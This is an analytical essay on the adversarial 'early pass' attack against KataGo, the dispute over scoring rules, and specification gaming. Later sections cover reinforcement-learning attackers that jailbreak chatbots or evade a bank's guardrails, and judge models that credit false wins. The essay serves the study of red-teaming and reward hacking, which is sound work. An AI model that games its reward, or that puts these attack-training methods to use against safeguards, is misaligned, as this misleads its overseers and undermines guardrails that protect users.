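Critics also objected to the choice of Tromp-Taylor rules, which are rare among human players but common among Go programs. Gleave had called them the standard for evaluation in computer Go, and another commenter replied that this was "absolutely misleading" because Chinese and Japanese scoring are far more common. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* does describe the Tromp-Taylor rules as not widely used. But in *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that as far as he knew every major attempt to train neural networks for Go had used area scoring, and that AlphaGo had used a variation on Tromp-Taylor.

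### Was the pass correct?

Under the researchers' rules, the pass was a blunder. As the worked example showed, KataGo could have captured the stray stones first and kept its whole lead. Passing gained it nothing and let the attacker end the game at once.

Under territory scoring, the same pass would have been reasonable because KataGo could still have made its captures in the clean-up phases. A network trained on both kinds of scoring might learn to pass under one and then do the same under the other.

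KataGo could also have learned from area-scored games to leave dead stones on the board, since passing is harmless when those stones lie in pass-alive territory. One commenter observed that the attack positions resemble this situation, although KataGo's groups are not strictly pass-alive. Either habit might explain why KataGo passed, but passing was still a mistake.

KataGo's behaviour when it searches also counts against the critics. As the earlier results showed, a modest amount of search makes KataGo play on instead of passing, because its own scoring code would give the game to the attacker. If its objective had been to win by human rules, looking further ahead should have confirmed that the pass was safe. The referee in the experiment used the same rules as KataGo's scoring code, so KataGo's network had favoured a move that both the referee and the rest of the program would count as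 a loss.

### Which critics changed their minds?

One Go player wrote in a web forum that the attack worked mainly because of an artefact of the automatic scoring. After another reader pointed out that KataGo avoids the trap when it searches more, the player said this claim was wrong and concluded that KataGo was playing badly in unfamiliar positions. In the same discussion, the critic who had blamed a mismatch in the rules also withdrew that claim and said it was surprising that self-play had left such a weakness.

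Others withdrew only some of their claims. The commenter who had argued most firmly that KataGo plays by human rules added a note that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first seemed, though he still thought the program behaved as people would want. Another critic retracted a remark that the Tromp-Taylor rules were outdated, but still suspected that the researchers had used strange settings. One of the critics' opponents, who had called the claim about human rules "definitely wrong", later decided that this was too strong because KataGo's modification does bring its rules a little closer to human practice.

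Pelrine's change of mind is better documented. In the Reddit thread with ARGleave, he first suspected that the attack exploited how KataGo implemented and documented the Tromp-Taylor rules, not the model itself. He pointed out that the rule settings alone did not prove KataGo had ever needed to capture dead stones during training. After Gleave explained the scoring code and the pass-alive condition, Pelrine, who was not yet a co-author of the paper, wrote that there was a lot of evidence for "something more than just an exploit against the rules".

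He suggested another origin for the mistake. KataGo might pass early in its ordinary games too, giving away territory it doesn't need, and so do the same when it does need the territory. Gleave thought this quite possible, since KataGo is optimised mainly to win and will sacrifice points for what looks like a surer win. Pelrine proposed checking whether KataGo's self-play games contain passes that lower its score without changing the winner.

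Several other commenters in the thread never accepted the result. One of them, a self-described 6-dan player, called the research worthless and said he had never heard of the rules.

### How much practice did KataGo have under these rules?

Wang and colleagues write that modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up a plurality of KataGo's training data. In a footnote, they cite a private estimate from Wu that the share was "a few %". Including rule sets that differ only in details such as self-capture and repeated positions, which should not matter for this attack, would raise it to about 10%, or as much as 20%.

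These descriptions are compatible because there are so many combinations of rules. If a program chose each of five settings by tossing a coin, each of the 32 possible rule sets would get about 3% of the games, and a slight preference for one would make it the most common. But Wu's estimate undercuts Gleave's stronger statement on Reddit that KataGo was "primarily" trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring.

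Wang and colleagues count about 56.6 million self-play games in the training of the strongest KataGo network they attacked. If Wu's percentages apply to games, 3% would be 1.7 million games, and the broader group would be 5.7 to 11.3 million. The attacker learned to predict the outcome of its own games after playing about 92,000. It is therefore hard to attribute KataGo's mistake to a lack of games under these rules.

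KataGo could still have had very little practice with the relevant positions. One Reddit commenter argued that the losing side in self-play keeps placing stones until there is nowhere left to play, so most dead stones are off the board before scoring. He gave no data, but his argument fits the researchers' conjecture that the attacker's games were unfamiliar to the network.

Search during self-play might also have kept these positions out of the training data. Wu wrote that KataGo used about 1,500 visits per move for the positions it learned from. With that much search, it would find that the early pass loses, and training would teach the network to prefer another move, but only if the position came up. Another commenter suggested that KataGo's search had probably considered such attacks during self-play and rejected them because it could refute them. If neither side ever plays the attack,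 the network doesn't learn how to answer it.

Gleave argued that because training teaches the network to imitate the search, a later network without search should play about as well as an earlier one with search, to the extent that the imitation succeeds. That may be true on average but still fail on boards that self-play seldom reaches.

The dispute over whether KataGo "knew" the rule involves a similar distinction, between the rules in KataGo's software and what its network has learned. Wang had defended the attack by saying that KataGo "was trained to be aware of" the technicality. One commenter replied that KataGo's developers had *programmed* it to be aware of the technicality, because its search applies the scoring rules exactly, but that training had only given the network an opportunity to learn it. The same distinction applies to an earlier correction to KataGo's rules. Wu changed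 how they treat one rare kind of position around the start of 2021, and he warns that networks trained under the old rules may misjudge it even in a newer version of the program.

### Is a network without search a fair opponent?

KataGo's designers meant the policy network to suggest moves for the search to examine, and some critics thought it unfair to test the network alone. One of them told Gleave that he had removed the program's safeguards and then drawn conclusions from its failure. Gleave partly agreed, saying it was fair to criticize the researchers for treating one component as if its designers had meant it to be robust by itself. But he pointed out that some bots on KGS play without search and regularly beat strong players.

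The objection limits what we can conclude from the result about KataGo as people normally run it. Wu wrote that programs like KataGo typically use millions or tens of millions of visits per move in serious matches, and that their networks are small so that the search can query them very often. The passing trick stops working at far fewer visits. But the objection doesn't shift the fault to the scorer, because the network still chose a losing move under the rules it was given. Whether anyone should rely on the network without search is a separate question.

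Wu, KataGo's creator, did not blame the scoring in his comments on Reddit, although he had an obvious reason to defend the program. He called the research good and interesting. He mainly criticized the label "near-superhuman" for KataGo with 64 visits. He argued that this estimate of its strength comes from ordinary positions, and that there was no reason to expect the same strength on boards so unlike those in its training.

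Wu had seen this kind of weakness in normal play too. Several programs trained by self-play misjudged many lines of the "flying dagger", a complicated opening sequence, so a well-prepared human could exploit them. Wu wrote that KataGo copes with it only because its developers added training on variations that people had selected. The example involves no scoring convention, so it makes a failure of KataGo's judgement in the attack games more plausible, but it doesn't show what caused the early passes.

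### Does the early pass suit the people who use KataGo?

Some critics argued that KataGo's behaviour is useful even if it breaks the letter of the rules. Most people who play against KataGo expect it to stop when the game is decided. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One* thought KataGo could easily be made to capture every dead stone before passing, but that this would be no fun for human opponents and would make the program worse for analysing games. Wang and colleagues say their own patch against early passing also frustrates human opponents, because it makes KataGo continue after a game is clearly won or lost.

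Training the network to recognise these positions might also weaken its play. One commenter argued that the training would take up capacity the network could use for more common positions, or make it too cautious about passing in general. Nobody in the discussion measured this effect.

The pass is hard to defend as a courtesy because KataGo has a separate setting for friendly passing, which was off. Someone who chooses computer rules and turns that setting off has asked for a program that finishes the game. If KataGo passes anyway, it has not followed those settings, even if a different user might have liked the pass.

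Early passes have also caused trouble on a real server. A former OGS moderator recalled in the thread that, a couple of years earlier, a cheat had found a way to make a bot pass too soon and had used it from several accounts. A second person began copying the trick. When the bot's owner didn't reply, the moderator shut down all the related bots, which returned a few days later after a fairly easy fix. The moderator did not name the program or give technical details, so the trick may have worked differently from the attack on KataGo. But the case shows that people will exploit a bot's passing when they can gain from it, even on a server where players can remove dead stones.

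The error Wang and colleagues found hardly matters to someone who runs KataGo with plenty of search. It matters more to anyone who runs the network without search in games with automatic scoring, and to researchers who want to know how a strong network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

### A mistake by KataGo and a gap in the scoring

The debate mixes three separate claims: that KataGo made a mistake under the rules it was given, that the mistake matters to users, and that the attack depends on a difference between the computer count and the human ruling. Critics often argued for the third claim as if it disproved the first. The researchers' replies about training and settings support the first claim, but the computer count and the human ruling still differ.

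The constructed board from the earlier scoring example shows how both can be true. KataGo plays White, and the table gives its result for each of two choices under each kind of ruling.

| | Computer count | Human ruling |
|---|---|---|
| **KataGo passes at once** | Loses by 38.5 | Wins by 167.5 |
| **KataGo captures the stray stones first** | Wins by 167.5 | Wins by 167.5 |

Under the computer count, passing was a mistake because it turned a win for KataGo by 167.5 points into a loss by 38.5. But the attack also depends on the scoring, since after an immediate pass the attacker wins under the computer count and KataGo wins under the human ruling.

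The attack depended on both a gap in the scoring and a mistake in KataGo's play. If the scorer had removed dead stones by agreement, KataGo's early pass would not have lost it the game, and the attacker would have earned no reward for provoking that pass. The attacker would also have lost, under either ruling, if KataGo had captured the stones.

This greatly weakens the conclusion that the fault lay only in the scoring. It also means that a defender of the attack cannot answer the critics just by showing that KataGo broke its own rules. The attacker found a bad move under the configured rules, but not a position that a Go player would regard as lost for KataGo, so whether the test succeeded depends on which of these it was meant to find.

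### What would happen if only the rules changed?

None of this explains why the network passes. The rule settings may have little effect on its play on these boards, so that it passes as it would under a more forgiving rule set. Or the settings may affect its play, but it still evaluates the position incorrectly. One could investigate this by running the network on the same board under different rules.

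The experimenter would take positions from the attack games shortly before KataGo passed and give each one to the network twice, once with area scoring and once with territory scoring. The stones, the move history and komi would stay the same. With area scoring, a pass lets the attacker end the game and win. With territory scoring, two passes lead to the clean-up phases, and because the attacker passed last, KataGo would move first. The experimenter would then compare

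P(pass | board, area scoring) and P(pass | board, territory scoring),

the probabilities that the policy network gives to passing. A network that used the rules well would give passing a much lower probability under area scoring.

A difference in KataGo's probability of passing under the two rule sets would not by itself show that the network recognizes the danger. Needless moves in one's own territory lose points under territory scoring, so the network has a reason to pass more often there even when passing is also safe under area scoring. The test therefore needs boards where passing is safe under both rule sets, such as the same positions after KataGo has captured the stray stones and secured its territory. If the rules changed the probability of passing no more on the attack boards than on the safe ones, there would be little evidence that the network was using the rules to detect the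 danger.

The choice of attack games could also distort the result. The attacker trained against KataGo with area scoring switched on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the attacker's exact pattern of stones may matter. Changing any part of the network's input might disrupt that pattern's effect and make KataGo less likely to pass, regardless of what the new setting meant. Games won by the hand-written programs would help check this, because those programs never adapted to KataGo's network.

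The experimenter should also examine the turns before the final one. If KataGo draws its moves from the policy network's probabilities, a 5% chance of passing on each of 50 turns gives it a 92% chance of passing at least once. A network could therefore respond correctly to the rules on most turns and still lose nearly every game to an attacker that can wait for it to pass.

The value network's forecasts provide a more direct test. Until KataGo passes, it is winning under either kind of scoring, provided that it goes on to capture the stray stones. A confident forecast at that point therefore does not show that the network has misunderstood the rules. Immediately after the pass, the network should predict a loss under area scoring, because the attacker can pass and end the game, but it should still predict a win under territory scoring. If it predicted a win in both cases, it would be failing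 to apply the rules even when only one more pass was needed to finish the game.

That result would support the critics' suspicion that KataGo plays these positions as if someone were going to remove the dead stones. The pass would still be a mistake, because the network would have received the right settings and not used them. If the forecasts differed, the fault would more likely be in the policy network, which would be recommending a pass that the value network could evaluate as losing.

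In his exchange with ARGleave, Wu proposed a different experiment, which was to train KataGo on positions like these, both to avoid the pass and to predict the attacker's pass in reply, then freeze it and attack it again. If a slightly altered attacker succeeded, the training would have protected KataGo only narrowly. This experiment would show how easily the weakness can be repaired, while changing the rules input would help to show where it comes from.

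Wang and colleagues do not report comparing rule settings in their analysis of the pass-adversary, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done so. The forum report of Wu's attempt to reproduce the attack doesn't mention changing the rules either. This comparison would not require training a new network, and KataGo's networks, the researchers' code and many of the game records are public.

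## Why would training find the scorer's errors, and is that specification gaming?

People who train an attacker usually want to learn about its opponent, but they reward the attacker for winning. This reward serves their purpose as long as every win exposes a fault in the opponent. If some wins come from the scorer's errors, training can raise the attacker's win rate while the designers learn nothing about the opponent. Researchers call this kind of problem specification gaming or reward hacking, though the two terms have slightly different definitions.

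### Two definitions

Specification gaming satisfies an objective as written without achieving its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies homework and gets the right answers without learning anything. They count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the main reward. In an adversarial test, the specification would therefore include the opponent's settings and the rule for ending the game. A poor choice of either could produce false wins even if the scorer counts correctly.

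They attribute gaming to how the designers specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A scorer that worked well with one attacker may therefore fail with a more capable one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy reward, which is what training uses. For an attacker π, let S(π) be the probability that it wins according to the scorer, and V(π) the probability that it wins according to the intended verdict. The scorer is hackable if there are two attackers, π and π′, such that

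S(π) < S(π′) but V(π) > V(π′).

Suppose one attacker wins 30% of its games, all by exposing real faults, and another wins 90%, all through the scorer's errors. The second attacker scores higher, but the designers would prefer the first, so the scorer is hackable.

A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable by this definition. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

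The first of these rewards is safe only if the robot's choices are not random. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns more under that reward than one that always cleans only the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if policies can choose their actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

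Attackers trained by reinforcement learning choose actions probabilistically. A scorer is therefore hackable if attackers can obtain false wins, genuine wins and losses in any proportions. It remains hackable even if we consider only very successful attackers, because one with false wins in 99% of its games still scores higher than one with genuine wins in 98%.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. Some policies that the two rewards rank differently are too complicated for training ever to find. For example, they say that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work should weight each disagreement between the rewards by the probability that training encounters it.

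Specification gaming is something an attacker does, whereas hackability is a relation between two ways of scoring. An attacker whose wins are all false is gaming its specification even if it had no genuine wins to give up.

### What were the Go researchers looking for?

Wang and colleagues' threat model assumes an attacker that plays one side of the game and tries to win by "standard play", meaning it can only place stones or pass. They contrast this with work by Lan and others, who made KataGo play badly at low search by adding two carefully chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker able to dictate its opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. Their threat model therefore excludes at least one kind of win, forced resignation, that would reveal nothing about KataGo's judgement.

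The researchers wanted evidence of a specific weakness in KataGo, so beating it by standard play, as a stronger Go player would, was still not enough. They knew it had to have weaknesses, because Go is too complex to play perfectly, but they expected self-play to have removed most of the ones that were easy to find.

The test therefore had a narrower purpose than the attacker's objective, which was to win. The researchers wanted the attacker to win by exploiting a flaw in KataGo. They judged what counted as a flaw by the rules KataGo was configured to use, and they chose those rules partly because KataGo should be strongest under them.

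### If every move was legal, was anything gamed?

A defender of the attack could argue that it isn't specification gaming, because the attacker made only legal moves and won under rules the researchers had declared in advance. KataGo played under the same rules and could have won by capturing a few stones. Players of any game look for unexpected ways to win, and a win still counts if the loser didn't foresee it.

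Krakovna and colleagues give this view some support. They write that researchers who develop learning algorithms aim to build agents that achieve a given objective. Whether an agent does so by using a loophole is "unimportant" in that setting, and finding one may even be a good sign. They also point out that a surprising solution can be what the designers hoped for. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with Move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. They place such moves on a spectrum with the robot arm that flipped its block over, and say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution.

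But legal moves can still be gaming, because gaming by definition satisfies the letter of the objective. The robot arm, for example, made only movements that its designers allowed. Whether a test was gamed depends on whether its designers got the outcome they wanted, and that depends on why they ran the test.

Suppose a Go club had run the same experiment to find positions in which KataGo misjudges who is winning under the club's own rules. The moves would be just as legal and the scoring just as public, but the attacker's wins would be useless to the club, though useful to a developer who wanted to know whether KataGo's network follows its rule settings. The defender is right about the test that Wang and colleagues describe because they wanted to find losing moves under KataGo's configured rules, not because the attacker obeyed the rules, which it would have done in either experiment.

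### Three cases

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes specification problems from robustness problems. Each of its small test environments has a performance function that measures the intended behaviour and that the agent cannot see. In a specification problem, the agent's reward differs from this function. In a robustness problem, the two agree, but the agent may still perform badly, for example because its surroundings have changed.

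An adversarial test involves two agents, so both problems can occur at once. The opponent may fail to cope with an unfamiliar situation while the attacker earns its reward for something the designers didn't want. We should therefore distinguish three ways an attacker can win.

**The opponent makes a mistake under agreed rules.** Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to stop it from passing too early, but the patch can make KataGo lose a game it would otherwise win. In a standoff that Go players call seki, neither side wants to move first, because the other side could then capture its stones. The right play is to leave the area alone and, if nothing else remains, to pass. In one such position, KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version is not allowed to pass, so it plays into the standoff, loses its stones and loses the game by 25.5 points. Software and human players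 would score the result the same way, so this is a true win for the other side, although the patch caused the mistake, not the network.

**The opponent and the scorer follow different rules.** Suppose a tester configures KataGo for territory scoring, which gives it a chance to capture dead stones after both sides pass, but the referee counts the board immediately after the second pass. KataGo's early pass could then be correct under the rules it was given, and the loss would expose the tester's mistake in setting up the match. If the purpose was to find faults in KataGo, an attacker that wins this way is gaming the specification.

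**The scorer malfunctions** when it fails to apply its declared rules. For instance, a counting routine might give the game to the wrong player whenever a group touches the edge of the board. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting software bugs as specification gaming. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the deeper problem in such cases is the designers' false assumption that the simulator worked as intended.

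An attacker might also cause the malfunction by changing the stored result or the code that calculates it. Researchers call this reward tampering, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. An attacker that can only place stones or pass has no obvious way to do this.

| | Does the win depend on an error by the opponent? | Does the scorer's ruling match the intended verdict? | Is it specification gaming? |
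|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent errs under agreed rules** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Opponent and scorer follow different rules** | No | No | Yes |
| **Scorer malfunctions** | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

If the standard is the set of rules that KataGo was configured to use, the passing attack belongs in the first row. KataGo's own search applies the same rules as the scorer, which counts against the critics who said that KataGo was playing by human rules and so, in effect, put the attack in the second row. Nothing suggests that the attack belongs in the third row, since the software counted the boards as its rules prescribe.

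If the standard is how Go players would rule, the attack doesn't fit any row. KataGo and the scorer had the same rules, and KataGo made a bad move under them, but Go players would reject the scorer's ruling. In Leike and colleagues' terms, KataGo then has a robustness problem and the attacker's training has a specification problem.

### How often would training choose a false win?

Under some simplifying assumptions, we can use how often each kind of win occurs before training to calculate how common false wins will be.

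Suppose the attacker starts from an initial policy a and receives a reward r of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. People who train language models often subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, so that the model doesn't lose abilities it already has. Training then looks for the policy q with the highest value of

E[r] − β · KL(q ‖ a).

The first term is the average reward, which here is the win rate. KL(q ‖ a), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from a. It is the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over attempts y drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

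Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, goes through the proof that this problem has a single best solution, which is

p(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute p into the objective, which then becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The first part does not depend on q. The second part penalizes q for differing from p, so the best choice is q = p.

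The solution multiplies the initial probability of every winning attempt by the same factor, exp(1/β). If y and y′ are both wins, this factor cancels when one divides their probabilities:

p(y) / p(y′) = a(y) / a(y′).

Training makes wins more common relative to losses, but it doesn't change the odds of one win relative to another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this property in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to explain why trained models often give so little variety. They add on the paper's project page (2026) that weakening the KL penalty does not help a rare solution catch up with a common one that earns the same reward.

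Suppose the initial policy gets a false win in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and exposes a real fault in 1 of every 1,000,000. The formula gives these results for three penalty strengths.

| | False wins | Genuine wins | Losses | Share of wins that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| **β = 0.2** | 12.9% | 0.013% | 87.1% | 99.9% |
| **β = 0.1** | 95.6% | 0.096% | 4.3% | 99.9% |
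| **β = 0.05** | 99.9% | 0.1% | below 0.001% | 99.9% |

The last column never changes, because it depends only on the initial odds of 1,000 to 1. Training does make genuine wins about 1,000 times more common, but a reviewer who looked at 100 wins chosen at random would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no genuine fault.

As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the initial policy with all losing attempts removed. Running the untrained attacker for a very long time and discarding its losses would give the same mixture of wins. The attacker can end up with false wins without any built-in preference for cheating, because the scorer gives true and false wins the same reward and the initial policy was more likely to produce false ones.

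### Why might false wins be easier to find?

The numbers in the example are invented, and the mathematics doesn't imply that false wins start out more common. They plausibly do when the opponent is a mature system, because its developers have probably looked for faults and fixed the easy ones, while perhaps nobody has tested the scorer nearly as hard. In Go, self-play fixes many of the opponent's faults automatically. This is only a tendency, however, because KataGo's self-play also used the disputed scoring and still left the early pass in place.

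The two best-known attacks on KataGo loosely fit this picture. Random legal moves could make an early version of KataGo pass in a losing position, so the first attacker could win almost immediately. Wang and colleagues needed about 2,223 GPU-days and 1 million games to train the later attacker, which captures ring-shaped groups. That was 109 times the computing time and 11 times the number of games needed for the first. Part of the difference in computing time arose because the later attacker trained against versions of KataGo that searched up to 131,072 positions per move, while the first trained against KataGo without search.

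Neither attacker was trained with the penalty in the formula, so the calculation does not directly describe their training. But one of the paper's side experiments suggests that the starting policy affects which wins an attacker finds. Against the patched KataGo, the attacker that began with random weights learned to capture rings. Another attacker began as a copy of an early KataGo network and learned to set up the seki standoffs described above. It consistently beat the patched version this way but lost to the unpatched one. There was only one attacker for each starting point, and their training may have differed in other ways.

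### What happens without the penalty?

Some researchers omit the penalty when they train language models to reason, because they consider it too conservative. Without it, the objective has no unique solution. An attacker that always wins gets the highest possible reward whether its wins are false, genuine or a mixture, so the kind of wins it ends up with depends on how learning proceeds.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified version in which a policy chooses directly among outcomes. If training follows the average reward uphill in very small steps, the probabilities of any two outcomes i and j change according to

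d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ,

where pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and Aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward. Two kinds of win have the same reward and therefore the same A. The right-hand side is then A · (pᵢ − pⱼ), which is positive whenever outcome i is already the more common. The policy produces the common outcome more often, so that outcome gets more reinforcement and pulls further ahead.

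The numerical example can be simplified by grouping all false wins into one outcome and all genuine wins into another. With A equal to the loss rate, the equation then makes the logarithm of the ratio of false wins to losses grow about twice as fast as the logarithm of the ratio of false to genuine wins. By the time the attacker wins 99% of its attempts, the ratio of false wins to losses has risen by a factor of about 99,000. The ratio of false to genuine wins has risen by the square root of that, about 314, from 1,000 to 1 to more than 300,000 to 1. Removing the penalty therefore makes the problem worse, because genuine wins make up only about 3 in every million attempts, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 with a weak penalty.

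Sinha and colleagues also found this effect in an experiment. They used GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, to train an agent on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. The agent ended up visiting mostly one region, even though they had added a bonus for varied behaviour.

Their conclusion that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable seems too strong for wins of equal value. As the attacker approaches a perfect record, the average reward approaches 1 and A approaches zero, so the odds between the two kinds of win change more and more slowly. A training run of realistic length could therefore leave some rare wins in the mixture.

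### When does the calculation fail?

A real neural network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman argues that in that case, weakening the penalty tends to push training towards a few reliable wins instead of the full mixture. He illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three correct outputs in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of the probability. When the penalty is weak enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective because it is correct more often.

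The output that dominates in this illustration was only the second most common of the three correct ones at the start. Dymetman chose the policies by hand rather than obtaining them by training, but they show that the initial odds alone need not determine which output dominates. If an attacker could carry out a genuine exploit more reliably than a false one, a weak penalty might favour the genuine exploit even though it was rarer at first.

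The formula also assumes that training takes every possible attempt into account, but in practice the attacker learns only from the attempts it makes. At the example's initial rates, an attacker that made 92,000 attempts, roughly the number of games the first Go attacker trained on, would get 92 false wins on average and have only about a 9% chance of getting any genuine wins. Limited exploration therefore tends to favour false wins even more than the formula suggests. Methods that encourage variety could help the attacker find rare genuine wins, but they would also help it find more errors in the scorer.

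The argument also assumes that genuine and false wins earn equal rewards. If a scorer gives marks instead of a win or loss, a difference d in reward multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring win by exp(d/β). GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that value, a genuine win that earned 0.007 more than a false one would overcome initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, if training found it. The same advantage for false wins would make them about a million times as common as genuine ones. Small biases in a graded scorer can therefore matter more than the initial odds.

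Even with equal rewards, the result reverses if genuine faults are easier to find than the scorer's errors. If the opponent fails in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and the scorer errs in 1 of every 1,000,000, about 99.9% of the wins after training are genuine. This could easily happen with a new system that nobody has tested much, or with a scorer that checks something simple and unambiguous, such as whether a runner has crossed a line.

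## Do attackers trained against language models win by misleading the judge?

Judging a chatbot's answer is harder than seeing whether a runner has crossed a line. Researchers who train attackers against language models usually use a judge model to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be another language model or a smaller classifier. People who have checked these judges' verdicts have found many false wins, but it is less clear whether training teaches attackers to produce them.

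### From stones to prompts

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) describes a typical training loop. The attacker is a language model that receives an objective, usually a harmful request that the opponent should refuse, and writes a prompt meant to make the opponent comply. The judge model scores the opponent's answer between 0 and 1 for how fully it meets the objective. The attacker can then read the answer and try again, until an answer scores above 0.9 or the attacker runs out of turns. The researchers run this exchange several times for each objective. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes prompts that scored above the average for those runs more likely and the others less likely.

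| | Attack on KataGo | Attack on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A network that places stones or passes | A language model that writes prompts |
| **Opponent** | A frozen KataGo network | A chatbot, sometimes with filters around it |
| **End of an attempt** | Two passes in a row | An answer, or the last of several |
| **Scorer** | Software that counts the board | A judge model that reads the answer |
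| **Standard for a win** | Modified Tromp-Taylor rules | A policy or list of criteria that the judge has to interpret |

The main difference is in the standard for a win. People argued about which rules should apply to the Go games, but the rules that the researchers chose gave a definite count. No written rules settle whether a chatbot's answer is a win for the attacker. A company can write a policy against giving financial advice, for example, but someone still has to decide whether a particular answer amounts to advice. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, call such rewards "non-verifiable", in contrast to rewards for mathematics or coding, where software can check the result. (Red-teaming is another name for adversarial testing.)

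Human reviewers also need a rule for what counts as a successful attack. Guo and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 and count only a 5. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a similar scale but counts any score of 3 or more, which includes partial compliance. It also counts instructions that would fail in practice, as long as the model tried to comply. The two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same answer is a genuine win.

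A false win over a chatbot may also reveal less than the disputed wins over KataGo. KataGo's early pass was a mistake under its configured rules, no matter how people would have scored the game. But if a judge counts an attack as a success when the chatbot properly refused, the chatbot may have made no mistake.

Judge models differ in how often they make such errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares the verdicts of several judges with the majority votes of human reviewers on 596 answers. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835, so about one in six of the wins it counted were false. Its recall was 0.974, so it missed few genuine wins. Three general-purpose language models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recalls ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the least sensitive one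 missed 94% of the answers that people considered harmful. An attacker's reported win rate can therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge.

### Training against a bank's guardrails

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained attackers against guardrails for financial services. Guardrails are filters that check a chatbot's incoming requests and outgoing answers against set policies. In early evaluations, they checked wins by hand and found that the reward could overstate the number of confirmed breaches. For instance, an attacker might have been credited with a win because a guardrail was offline, or because a judge credited an answer that correctly refused the request.

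In each training round, a goal generator proposes 4 goals and the attacker writes 12 attacks for each. A scorer gives every answer a compliance score c between 0 and 1, and the attacker's reward is r = 1 − c. A score below 0.25 counts as a break of the policy, but an answer that only partly complies with the policy can still earn some reward. Training then compares each attack with the others for the same goal by calculating

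A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attacks with a positive A become more likely, and those with a negative A become less likely.

Suppose the guardrail holds against all 12 attacks on one goal. The judge correctly gives 11 of them a reward of 0 but mistakenly gives the twelfth a 1. The twelfth attack then has an A of about 2.4, and the others have about −0.2 each. If the judge had scored all 12 correctly, the attacker would have learned nothing from them, because the researchers discard groups whose rewards barely vary. On goals where the guardrail never fails, even partly, the judge's errors could supply the whole training signal.

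The researchers have two rules to stop technical failures from counting as wins. If the opponent's answer is empty, or the software cannot read the scorer's output, the attack gets c = 1, the score for full compliance, and so earns no reward. The researchers then remove it from the training batch so that it does not count as an ordinary loss. A readable verdict can still be wrong, so they also studied two further checks, one on the attack and one on the answer.

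### Does the attack contain the required data?

In one of the bank's tasks, the opponent is a detector that should flag personal data. The attacker receives an item, such as a phone number, and has to write a text that contains it without triggering the detector. If the attacker leaves the number out, the detector may be correct to flag nothing, but a reward based only on the detector's output would still count this as a win.

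The bank's system already withholds the reward unless it finds a direct match for the required item. Direct matching can also reject valid attacks that disguise the item but leave it recoverable, so Liu and colleagues tested more flexible checkers on cases where they knew the right answer. A checker's false-presence rate is the share of texts without the item that it accepts, which could let false wins through. Its false-absence rate is the share of texts with the item that it rejects, which could cause it to miss genuine wins.

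| Checker | False presence, attacker's texts | False absence, attacker's texts | False presence, public set | False absence, public set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier language-model verdicts** | 13.5% | 11.0% | – | – |
| **Text recognition and matching** | 5.0% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| **Jev** | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

There were 800 cases from the attacker and 1,200 from the public set. Opus 4.8 is a general-purpose language model from Anthropic. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is a specialised model for making decisions.

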